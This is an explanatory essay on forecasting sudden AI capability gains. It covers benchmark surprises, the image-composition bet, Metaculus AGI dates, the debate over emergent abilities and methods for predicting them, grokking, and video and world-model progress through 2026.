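Converted to log-odds, the Hypermind crowd's forecasts rise by 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 from one date to the next, which is fairly close to a steady rate. The crowd had in effect allowed for the S-curve rather than drawing a straight line in percentage points, but it still missed, because the actual gain in the first year was 2.6. The jump is also clear in doublings, at 2.9 compared with an expected 0.9, so it does not depend on the choice of scale.

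The early MATH scores could not have shown how fast to expect progress, because they came from a couple of models and few people had yet worked hard on the benchmark. Minerva was one of the first serious attempts at it, as Codex was at writing short programs. Christiano had expected sudden gains mostly in abilities that few people were trying to improve, and new benchmarks often get little attention in their first year or two. A trend fitted to that period mostly measures how models perform when nobody has prepared them for the test.

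A base rate from other new benchmarks would probably have been more useful. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. One case found with hindsight proves little, but forecasters could have collected many such cases in 2021 and given wider ranges. They had no clear warning from their own record. Open Philanthropy cites a July 2021 review of 64 resolved AI questions that found weak evidence that forecasters had instead tended to expect progress too soon.

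In the year after Minerva, the best MATH score rose by another 0.8 in log-odds, much closer to the rate the crowd had assumed. Minerva's gain therefore looks more like a one-time jump than the start of faster progress, though one year is very little evidence. Progress did not stay near the assumed rate. By 2025, the best models scored above 97% on a 500-problem subset, while the crowd had expected 52% by then.

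### A bet on pictures

OpenAI announced DALL-E, which produced pictures from written descriptions, in January 2021. DALL-E 2 followed in April 2022 with far more convincing images. Google announced Imagen that May, and in August Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, which people could download and run themselves. The three 2022 models are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture remains.

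DALL-E 2 was poor at composition, which means arranging several objects as the prompt describes. Asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it usually drew the right shapes and colours but mixed up which went where. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, guessed that a slightly better language model would fix most such errors within months. A reader called Vitor disagreed. He thought the errors showed that the system had no internal model of the world, and that solving the problem would be as hard as building general AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus had long argued, similarly, that composition would need a different approach.

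In June 2022, according to *Astral Codex Ten*'s "Now I Really Won That AI Bet", Alexander bet Vitor $100 that by 1 June 2025 an image model would get three of five prompts right in every detail, with ten tries at each. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

Alexander claimed victory in September 2022. Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* gave Imagen three out of five, Google's Parti two, and DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion none. Alexander had substituted robots for people because Imagen would not draw people. Readers objected, and the data-labelling company Surge AI asked ten of its raters to judge the images. The raters clearly accepted only the cat, split evenly on whether the llama had a bell on its tail, and unanimously rejected the robot as looking like a farmer. Alexander then withdrew his claim.

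| Scene | Imagen, September 2022 | DALL-E 3, January 2024 | Imagen 3, December 2024 | GPT-4o, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in a library; the raven on her shoulder has a key in its mouth | No | No | No | Yes |
| Man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Child on a llama that has a bell on its tail | Split | No | Yes | Yes |
| Astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick | No | No | No | Yes |
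| Farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Surge's staff judged the first two models, and Alexander judged the third. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave that model a higher score, four out of five. GPT-4o got all five on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won.

Some forecasters expected progress too soon. The Metaculus crowd gave a 90% chance of yes on *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality*, but the answer was no. Alexander's own guess of a few months was also much too early. He was right, though, that the problem would be solved without general AI, which Vitor had bet against.

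Marcus, in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, accepted the result but denied that GPT-4o had mastered composition. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them, deliberately or not. When he asked for a new scene with five characters, including a one-armed person and a three-headed bear, GPT-4o failed four times in a row. Vitor also came to think that counting the best of ten images made the test too easy. The pictures can't show whether a model has the internal understanding that Vitor thought necessary. GPT-4o's success is also weak evidence of what scale alone would have done, because it draws with the same network that handles its text, whereas DALL-E 2 was a separate image generator.

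New combinations have since become easier for image models to draw. In 2022 Marcus gave a horse riding an astronaut as an example of a typical failure. Willison (2026) shows an image from ChatGPT Images 2.0 in which a horse rides an astronaut, who rides a pelican, which rides a bicycle with a police car behind it. The astronaut unexpectedly has gripping toes. By November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6*, people were making 4 billion images a week with the company's tools and could edit a picture repeatedly while keeping its characters consistent.

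### The Metaculus date for weakly general AI

Longer-range forecasts also changed sharply around the time DALL-E 2 came out. Since 2020, Metaculus had asked when developers would announce the first "weakly general" AI, a standard well below the ability to replace human workers. A single system would have to be able to pass a version of the Turing test, do well on the mathematics section of a US college entrance exam and explore every room of the video game Montezuma's Revenge, among other tasks.

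*6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (Leong, 2022) reported a sudden fall on 12 April 2022 in the Metaculus community's predicted date for AGI, and a reader of the post supplied the earlier high and low points. New Savanna's *The end of the world is getting nearer* (2022) recorded the date through the rest of the year, and The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave the figure for early 2023.

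| Date of the forecast | Expected arrival of weakly general AI |
|---|---|
| August 2020 | 2032 |
| October 2021 | 2047 |
| Early April 2022 | 2042 |
| 12 April 2022 | 2036 |
| 21 April 2022 | January 2032 |
| 19 June 2022 | January 2029 |
| 9 December 2022 | October 2027 |
| Early 2023 | January 2026 |

*Astral Codex Ten's Mantic Monday 4/18/22* linked the April fall to three announcements: DALL-E 2, Google's language model PaLM, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind model that showed developers had been using their training compute inefficiently. Alexander doubted that these justified halving the expected wait from twenty years to ten, because he could think of four or five equally exciting results in the previous decade. Gwern, in a discussion of *Metaculus predicts weak AGI in 2 years and AGI in 10*, thought the forecast date had started to change direction in about December 2021, before any of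 the three announcements.

The group forecasting on the question had also changed. It grew from 284 to 354 people in a month, and many of them had probably read a very pessimistic essay that Yudkowsky had just published. If the newcomers already expected AI soon, the forecast date could have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

A forecast can reasonably drift one way and then jump back. In *Alex Lawsen on forecasting AI progress*, Lawsen, an adviser at the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains that when the only evidence for slow progress is that nothing has happened, a forecaster should make a tiny adjustment each day and a large one when something does happen. This fits the direction of the moves but not their size. A slide from 2032 to 2047 in fourteen months is far more than a series of tiny adjustments, and Codex appeared during that period.

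Forecasters were also poor at predicting their own changes of mind. Tamay (2020), in *when will top forecasters expect the first Artificial General Intelligence*, asked what date the best Metaculus forecasters would give in July 2022. The community predicted May 2035, but the top forecasters' date turned out to be June 2030. If people expect evidence to move their forecast in one direction, they should move it already. Forecasts later swung the other way, and by about October 2025 the community's date for weakly general AI had slipped from January 2026 to September 2027.

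## 2022 onward: can sudden new abilities be predicted from smaller models?

In June 2022, the month of Minerva's surprising MATH score, a paper by mostly Google researchers gave forecasters a broader reason to expect surprises. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay et al., 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On the tasks it charted, scores stayed close to random guessing as models grew, then climbed steeply past a certain size.

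"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" measures model size mainly by training compute, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of training). GPT-3 models could barely add or subtract three-digit numbers until the version with 13 billion parameters, which took 2.3 × 10^22 FLOPs to train. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam from Steinhardt's contest, they did no better than guessing until the version with 175 billion parameters, which took about thirteen times as much compute.

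Sudden new abilities were hard to forecast from smaller models. Scaling laws described a steady fall in a model's error at predicting text, but a forecaster who had only the small models' MMLU scores saw a flat line at 25%. Fitting an S-curve to those scores does not help much, because the flat start could precede either an early rise or a very late one.

Flat scores had already misled GPT-3's developers on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Their largest model did no better than chance, and they suspected its basic design was the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance with a similar design and about eight times the compute. Wei and colleagues noted that no model could yet do dozens of the tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and thought new abilities were most likely to appear on those tasks. They also warned that the scale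 at which an ability appears is not fixed, since better training data could let a smaller model gain it.

### The scoring-rule argument

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it has the same chance p of getting each token right, and a correct answer needs L tokens in a row, then

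accuracy ≈ p^L

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.80 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

A model that goes from 0.80 to 0.95 per token has improved by 15 points in per-token accuracy and 49 points in whole-answer accuracy. Small tests exaggerate the contrast. The model in the top row gets about one answer in a thousand right, so it has a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions. It then looks as if it can't do the task, even though it gets half the tokens right.

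Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Performance jumped suddenly with model size when they counted wrong answers, but improved smoothly when they counted wrong tokens. Even when they marked whole answers right or wrong, the smallest models scored above chance once there were many more test questions.

They then looked at the jumps other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench. More than 92% of them appeared under two scoring rules, one that required an exact match with the right answer and one that gave full credit for ranking the right option first. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities were from the truth. BIG-Bench also has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten families of models. With about 88,000 combinations,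 a few sharp rises are likely by chance alone.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes jumps created on purpose by changing how networks were scored. Networks that classify handwritten characters improve steadily with size, but an ability seemed to appear suddenly when a network got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

Stanford's AI institute, HAI, covered the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues in an article with a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", which goes well beyond the evidence. The researchers did not rule out emergent abilities in language models. They claimed only that the reported cases were probably products of the analysis. They also acknowledged that their formula assumes a model's errors on different tokens are independent, which is not strictly true.

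### Why the argument did not end there

Jason Wei answered the critics in a personal blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. Wei pointed out that someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38, and that partial credit for 37 is not much use to them. A smoother score would be valuable if it could predict when models will start getting whole answers right, but Wei had not seen substantial evidence that it could. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, made a similar objection in Quanta Magazine (2024), saying that Schaeffer and colleagues had not explained how to predict which scores would rise abruptly, or when.

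Performance on some tasks still improves abruptly under smooth scores. Wei gave the example of writing English in the phonetic alphabet, where even the model's average error on the correct answer has a large kink. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) scored MMLU answers as right or wrong, by the probability the model gave to the correct option, and by the Brier score. Improvement began at about the same point under all three measures. Errors compounding over a long answer cannot explain this, because an MMLU answer is a single letter.

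The scoring rule therefore explains many jumps, especially on tasks with long exact answers, but probably not all of them. Forecasters can use this argument without knowing how many jumps it explains. If a measure improves early in small models and has a stable relationship to the score people care about, forecasters can predict even a steep later rise in that score.

### Four ways to forecast a score

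**Counting rare successes.** OpenAI did this for GPT-4 on HumanEval, the set of 164 short programming problems it had introduced with Codex. A small model that fails a problem on its first attempt may still solve it once in several hundred. Many attempts therefore turn an apparent zero into a small but measurable pass rate. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the relationship as

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

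where C is training compute and α and k are constants fitted to the small models. Suppose that the left-hand side falls by 30% for every tenfold increase in compute. A problem with a 1% pass rate would then go to 4%, 10% and 21% over three such increases. The pass rate speeds up, but the quantity being extrapolated follows a simple curve throughout.

OpenAI registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training, using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were close for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest. This is the longest-range success of the four methods, but it works only if every small model solves every problem at least once, so it excludes the problems where a surprise is most likely.

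GPT-4 was surprising in a different way on Hindsight Neglect, a task on which models had been getting worse as they grew. Extending that trend would have predicted a poor score, but GPT-4 reversed it.

**Finding a threshold in training loss.** Loss is a model's average error at predicting the next token, so lower is better. Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. Models with the same loss got about the same scores on twelve tests, whatever their size. On eight tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and two versions of GSM8K (a set of school maths problems), scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. At that loss, a model gives the correct next token a typical probability of e^(−2.2), or about 11%.

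*Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025) reports the same pattern on much simpler memory tasks, where models of nearly every size gained each ability at about the same loss. Since scaling laws predict loss well, a developer who knows the loss threshold for an ability can calculate how much compute a new model needs to reach it. But researchers can only find the threshold once some model has crossed it. The threshold also depends on the training text. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same loss corresponds to the same ability across model sizes and even architectures, as long as the training data stay the same.

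Researchers outside the big companies can rarely train a series of models themselves. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used 77 public models from 21 families. They found that three underlying numbers captured about 97% of the variation in the models' scores on standard benchmarks, and that the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. Within a family, ability rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but families differed in how much ability they got for a given amount of compute.

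They then assumed that the log-odds of success on a harder task rise in a straight line with these abilities:

log-odds of the score = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁ to S₃ are the model's three abilities, and the other terms come from fitting the formula to weaker models. Epoch AI's capability index uses a similar idea, with one ability instead of three.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the formula to the 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model, and predicted the scores of the other 30. For arithmetic, they lowered the compute limit to a quarter as much because too many of the 47 already had nearly perfect scores. On four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, the predictions matched the rise in scores well, even when most of the fitted models scored only slightly above chance. Predictions from compute alone were much worse. The same approach used weaker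 models to predict GPT-4's score as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps.

When forecasters predict the performance of models that already exist, they can easily choose, perhaps unintentionally, a formula that happens to fit. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including the far larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions on the emergent tasks remained accurate. Twelve well-chosen models gave much the same curves as all 47, so forecasters can use the method without testing as many models. But it still needs some models that have begun to succeed at the task.

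**Fine-tuning a small model.** This is the only one of the four methods designed for tasks on which every available model is still at chance. Fine-tuning means giving a trained model some further training on examples of a particular task. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that it makes an ability appear in weaker models, and that more examples move the threshold further. They described the score with a line that stays flat and then bends upwards:

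score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's loss, B is the score from guessing, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. They fine-tuned many saved copies of one 3-billion-parameter model, taken at different stages of its training, on different numbers of examples. This showed how E changed with the number of examples, D:

E = k × (log D)^a + c

Snell and colleagues extended that curve down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt, which gave them a forecast for models with no fine-tuning. They checked it against models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. On all four tests, the forecast missed the true threshold by at most 0.1 units of loss. That error can still correspond to a large difference in model size. They estimate that in Meta's LLaMA 2 family, 0.15 units separates a model with 70 billion parameters from one with about 325 billion.

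On MMLU and GSM8K, they could make successful forecasts from models with about a quarter of the compute needed for the ability to appear. On the other two tests, they needed models with about half. They also tried APPS, a hard programming benchmark on which the largest LLaMA 2 model solved 0.16% of the problems. They predicted that LLaMA 2 models would start to succeed on it at around 325 billion parameters, with a range from 250 to 500 billion. Nobody could check this because the largest LLaMA 2 model has only 70 billion.

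| Method | What it needs | How far ahead it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Counting rare successes | Small models that solve every problem at least once in many attempts | 1,000 times the compute |
| Threshold in training loss | The same training data, and a model that has already crossed the threshold | Cannot predict a first appearance |
| Comparing public models | Benchmark scores for a dozen or more models, some of them above chance | From Llama 2 7B's compute to Llama 3.1 405B |
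| Fine-tuning a small model | Access to the model's parameters, and training examples for the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times the compute |

These ranges are easier to judge when converted to time. Ho and colleagues roughly estimated that ten times the compute equals about eight months of progress at the frontier. At that rate, a thousandfold lead gives about two years' warning, while the fine-tuning method gives only two to five months, on the tasks where forecasters most need warning.

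Recent work has the same limitation. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) describes a simple curve that predicted scores at up to 6.7 times more compute, with an average error below three percentage points. The curve was fitted only to models that scored at least five points above chance, because scores closer to chance were too noisy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports forecasts about 18 times ahead, but within a single training run, using the first 80,000 steps to predict performance at step 1.4 million.

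### How often scores follow a predictable curve

Successful forecasts on a few well-known benchmarks don't show how common predictable tasks are. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier scaling study, plotting each score against the models' loss. Only 18 tasks (39%) followed a smooth curve that a forecaster could extend. On the other 28, scores got worse as models improved, went up and down, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret, or stayed flat and then rose suddenly.

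The other 61% were not all sudden jumps. They also included noise and reversals, which make forecasts wrong too but are different problems. Some of the irregularity came from the experimental set-up. CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, gave an up-and-down curve in one study and a clean one in another, and the two studies differed in details such as the number of answer choices. BoolQ, a reading test, seemed to have no trend in one study because the models in that study were too similar in loss. Forecasters can't assume that a good curve will still hold if the prompt format changes.

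Poor tuning of small models may also have caused some of the disorder in earlier studies. Before training a model, developers choose settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the parameters. In the 2026 study *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues trained models with 4 to 34 million parameters and found that small models are especially sensitive to these settings. They could see no scaling law when they tried four combinations of settings per size, but they got an accurate one with 256. This result is about loss rather than test scores, and they warn that extrapolation still magnifies small errors.

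Whether a model shows a new ability can also depend on its random seed, the number that determines its starting parameters and the order of its training examples. Most scaling studies train one model of each size, so they can't separate the effect of size from the effect of the seed. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models from hundreds of seeds to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that mostly failed. Depending on the seed, performance on the same task could rise smoothly with size or jump suddenly.

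As the models got larger, the share that succeeded rose gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. The models still fell into two groups, those that succeeded and those that failed, when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact marking with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule was not the whole explanation here either. Models with fewer than three layers never learned the skill. This was the one real threshold, and it was well below the size at which most models succeeded.

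Suppose one in ten training runs at a certain model size learns a task. A researcher who trains five models of that size has a 59% chance of seeing all five fail, and could easily conclude that models of that size cannot learn the task. A forecast for a single large model should therefore give both the probability that it will learn the task and its expected score if it does.

Training a large model 80 times would cost far too much, so for MMLU, Zhao and colleagues used an existing model with half a billion parameters instead. They randomised its final attention layer and output layer, then trained it further on different mixtures of news and MMLU questions, repeating this 80 times for each mixture. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most models scored near zero because they did not answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one scoring near zero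 and the other scoring 25% or higher. Above 20%, all of them scored around chance or higher. A model three times the size did so reliably when MMLU questions made up only 10% of the text.

This suggests that part of the sudden rise on MMLU comes from learning how to answer multiple-choice questions, which has little to do with knowing law or chemistry. No one knows how much random seeds matter for frontier models. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), which reviews attempts to predict test scores from smaller models, still describes reliable prediction as a challenge.

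### Sudden changes during training

Abilities can also appear suddenly as a single model trains. These cases are easier to study because researchers can save the network at every stage and look inside it.

The best-understood example is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, performs badly on new ones for a long time, and then improves sharply. Researchers usually study it with modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a clock. On a clock with 113 hours, 100 + 50 = 37. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) showed how small networks learn to do this task. They convert each number into a rotation around a circle and add two numbers by combining their rotations.

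Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it was present at each stage of training. They divided training into three phases, in which the network memorises the examples, then gradually builds the general method alongside the memorised answers, and finally removes the memorised answers. Performance on new examples improves sharply only in the last phase. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised answers interfere with the general method until then. The internal measures rose throughout the long period when performance on new examples was flat.

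*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of AI models, describes a leading explanation for why networks switch from memorising to a general method. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Under this penalty, the general method eventually replaces memorising because it is more efficient. The explanation gained support by correctly predicting "ungrokking", in which a network loses the general solution it had learned.

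Language models undergo a similar sudden change when induction heads form. An induction head is a part of the network that finds an earlier appearance of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. These heads help models pick up patterns from a prompt without further training. They form within a short window, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) reports that no scheduled change in the training settings coincides with it. Researchers commonly track them by subtracting a head's attention to the wrong earlier label from its attention to the right one, as described in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024).

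Researchers have started to predict when a sudden new ability will appear. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a simplified model, the waiting time grows with the square of the input's length, so doubling the input makes the wait four times as long.

Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tried to give advance warning for individual training runs. An induction head relies on a simpler component that forms earlier and keeps track of the previous token. Across 30 small language models that differed only in their random seed, when this component formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models gained induction. The median warning was 975 training steps, or about 15% of the run.

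Howe also looked for false alarms, which earlier work on warning signs had mostly neglected. He built an artificial language in which tracking the previous token is useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not develop induction. The warning sign appeared in all ten, but a stricter rule that combined several parts of the mechanism gave no false alarms. An internal measure can therefore give real warning, but only if researchers understand the mechanism well enough to tell a step towards the ability from something that just looks like one.

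According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers usually derive such measures from a mechanism that has finished forming, then apply them to earlier stages of training. This is a serious obstacle to predicting new abilities, because nobody has a finished mechanism to study for an ability that no model has yet. The experiments also use very small networks on simple tasks, which is a long way from predicting whether next year's model will be able to run a research project.

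### New training methods, prompts and tools

All these methods assume that developers will keep doing roughly the same thing on a larger scale, so they can't predict the effects of a technique that nobody has tried. OpenAI's small models were trained with the same method as GPT-4. Snell and colleagues used models that differed little except in size and amount of training text, and warned that the forecasts might fail for models trained in another way.

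Addition shows how much a technique can matter. With a few examples in the prompt, GPT-3 needed 3.1 × 10^23 FLOPs of training to make progress on four- and five-digit sums. Wei and colleagues also describe LaMDA models fine-tuned to write out their intermediate steps, which helped with eight-digit sums in models trained with only 8.9 × 10^19 FLOPs, about 3,500 times less. Fine-tuning accounts for some of the difference, but a curve of GPT-3's plain answers would not have revealed that difference. Tools can have the same effect, since a model with a calculator doesn't have to get every digit right itself.

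Forecasters can predict how much a technique will help once it exists. Ruan and colleagues tested weak models on GSM8K with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering, and correctly predicted how much it would help stronger models. They could not have used the same method to predict that somebody would think of chain-of-thought prompting. The forecasters who underestimated Minerva had the same problem, because its score depended more on its methods than on its size.

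Training after the initial stage adds uncertainty. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that this later training often brings out abilities a model already had, so models with similar training compute can end up with very different scores. Forecasts based on the initial training loss leave out this later stage, and a change there produced the reasoning models of 2024.

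Researchers still disagree about what causes sudden gains in ability, and Zhao and colleagues call the dispute "one of the most heated debates in modern AI". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is a review of the evidence by a large group of experts, and grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. It focuses on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, where it describes uncertainty as high.

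## 2024 to 2026: video, interactive worlds and milestones without a common scale

The methods for predicting new abilities from smaller models all need a score to extrapolate. When AI systems began to generate convincing video in 2024, no long-running test could provide one. Forecasters could see that each system did something new, but they couldn't measure how far ahead of a trend it was. They relied instead on human votes, prediction markets and, by 2026, games that were new to every AI system.

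### Video from Sora to late 2026

In February 2024 OpenAI announced Sora, which turned a written description into up to a minute of silent video. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora is much more than a text-to-video generator*, OpenAI acknowledged that glass did not break properly, food did not always change when eaten, and objects appeared from nowhere. OpenAI expected larger models to fix these problems and thought scaling up video generators could lead to general simulators of the physical world.

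| System | Announced | Clip length | New compared with earlier systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sora (OpenAI) | February 2024 | Up to a minute | Scenes that hold together for many seconds |
| Veo 2 (Google) | December 2024 | 8 seconds | More realistic motion |
| Veo 3 (Google) | May 2025 | 8 seconds | Speech and sound effects generated with the picture |
| Sora 2 (OpenAI) | September 2025 | About 10 seconds at launch | Sound, and more plausible physics than Sora |
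| Seedance 2.5 (ByteDance) | July 2026 | 30 seconds | Extensions to several minutes |
| Kling 4.0 (Kuaishou) | September 2026 | 30 seconds | 4K resolution at that length |

OpenAI illustrated Sora 2's physics with a missed basketball shot. The ball bounced off the backboard, whereas earlier models tended to move it into the hoop anyway. ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) describes longer clips and more control in Seedance 2.5, which accepts up to 30 images, 10 videos and 10 sound recordings as references. The figures for Kling come from the Chinese technology site 钛媒体's *价格从“元”降到“分”，AI视频的下半场开打了*.

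Clip length would make a misleading trend line. It fell from a minute to eight seconds and then rose only to 30 seconds, even though the later systems added sound and better motion. The minute-long clips were also demonstrations that OpenAI chose, while the later figures are mostly for clips that customers could make.

Long clips are hard to generate partly because many video models remove noise from every frame at once. According to Scientific American's *AI Video Streaming Is Coming. Will It Be Watchable?*, newer methods generate one frame at a time, which needs much less computation at each step. Tianwei Yin, who helped develop one of these methods, expected systems to produce five-minute videos by the following year and hour-long ones not long after.

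By November 2026, sound was standard in AI video and most clips ran for 15 to 30 seconds, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). Google's Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash led both video rankings on the voting site Arena. But that month, DoNews' *实测｜想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？* collected many complaints from creators, including characters' faces that changed from one shot to the next, noodles that moved implausibly when picked up, and Chinese shop signs that came out as gibberish.

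OpenAI had closed Sora's consumer app by then, seven months after launch. Activant Capital's *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026) cites reported computing costs of $15 million a day and total in-app revenue of $1.4 million. The closure had more to do with money than with what the model could do, so a forecaster who tracked only which products were on sale would have mistaken it for a decline in capability.

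### Worlds that respond to the user

Unlike a video, which plays the same way every time, a generated world has to respond when someone moves through it and keep what was behind them the same when they turn round. Google DeepMind's first Genie, from early 2024, learned to do this for simple two-dimensional games from videos of people playing them.

| Model | Date | Resolution | Speed | How long the world stays consistent |
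|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie | Early 2024 | 160 × 90 pixels in training | About 1 frame a second | A memory of 16 frames |
| Genie 2 | December 2024 | 360p | Slower than real time | 10 to 20 seconds |
| Genie 3 | August 2025 | 720p | 24 frames a second | Several minutes |

PetaPixel's *15 Mind-Blowing Interactive Worlds Google’s Genie 3 AI Can Create* (2025) reports that Genie 2 users could perform only a small set of actions, while Genie 3 users could explore freely and interact with objects. Genie 3 users could also change the world by typing, a feature that NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3* calls "promptable world events". Genie 3 generates each frame from earlier ones and uses details from up to a minute before, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds*.

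If "several minutes" means three, Genie 3's worlds lasted 9 to 18 times as long as Genie 2's, after eight months of further work. This looks like a jump, but nobody can say how many years of progress it was, because there was no established rate to compare it with. There are only three Genie models, and DeepMind described the first one's memory in frames and the others' in seconds or minutes.

In January 2026 the Chinese company AISphere released PixVerse R1. 王 (2026) describes it in *三条路线、一个赛点，谁能在AI视频的万亿牌局中笑到最后？* as the first real-time world model to run at 1080p. Its frames have 2.25 times as many pixels as Genie 3's, but higher resolution is not evidence that a world stays consistent for longer.

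### Ratings from human votes

Without a test that has right answers, trackers can show people two videos made from the same prompt, hide which model made each, and ask which is better. Rating systems turn thousands of these votes into one number per model. Most use a form of Elo, which chess federations developed to rank players. If model A has rating R_A and model B has rating R_B, then

chance that A wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

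For a 100-point lead, the exponent is −0.25 and 10^(−0.25) is 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64%, of the votes. A 200-point lead gives 76%, and a 400-point lead 91%.

In the original system, the ratings change after every contest:

new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how fast ratings move. With K = 32, a model with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points if it wins and drops about 20 if it loses. An upset moves the ratings more because it is more surprising. AI leaderboards often fit all the votes together instead of updating after each one, so the order of the votes doesn't matter.

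Small rating leads mean very little. In mid-November 2026, two versions of Google's Gemini 4 led Arena's general ranking with 1526 and 1522 points. A 4-point lead corresponds to winning 50.6% of votes, and 金融界's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) treats it as a tie. On a test in which people judge interactive 3D scenes, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 1318 points and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 1271. If these scores work like ordinary Elo ratings, people would prefer Astra's scene about 57% of the time.

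Ratings can reveal a jump, such as when a new leader beats the last by 150 points instead of the usual 20. But they can't show how close a model is to a goal such as making a feature film, because only the differences between ratings matter. Adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave the predicted win rates unchanged, so no particular rating means "good enough". A model could lead its rival by 100 points even if both fail to keep the main character's face consistent after a minute, and votes on short clips wouldn't reveal that failure.

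In the same November ranking, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 came sixth for video. Its successor, Seedance 2.5, came seventh, although it could make 30-second clips. Including clips of professional footage in the ranking would give its scale a fixed point, but only for short videos.

### A market on feature films

With a milestone question, forecasters ask directly whether a goal will be met. They write down what would count as success, set a deadline and estimate the probability. On a prediction market such as Manifold, which runs mostly on play money, people trade shares that pay out if the event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate.

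In early 2023, Scott Alexander asked Manifold's users whether an AI would be able to make a full, high-quality film from a prompt by early 2028. The question, *Will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie*, gives the example prompt "make me a 120 minute Star Trek / Star Wars crossover". The film should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film", but it can count even if people can tell that an AI made it. The system need not be public as long as someone confirms that it exists.

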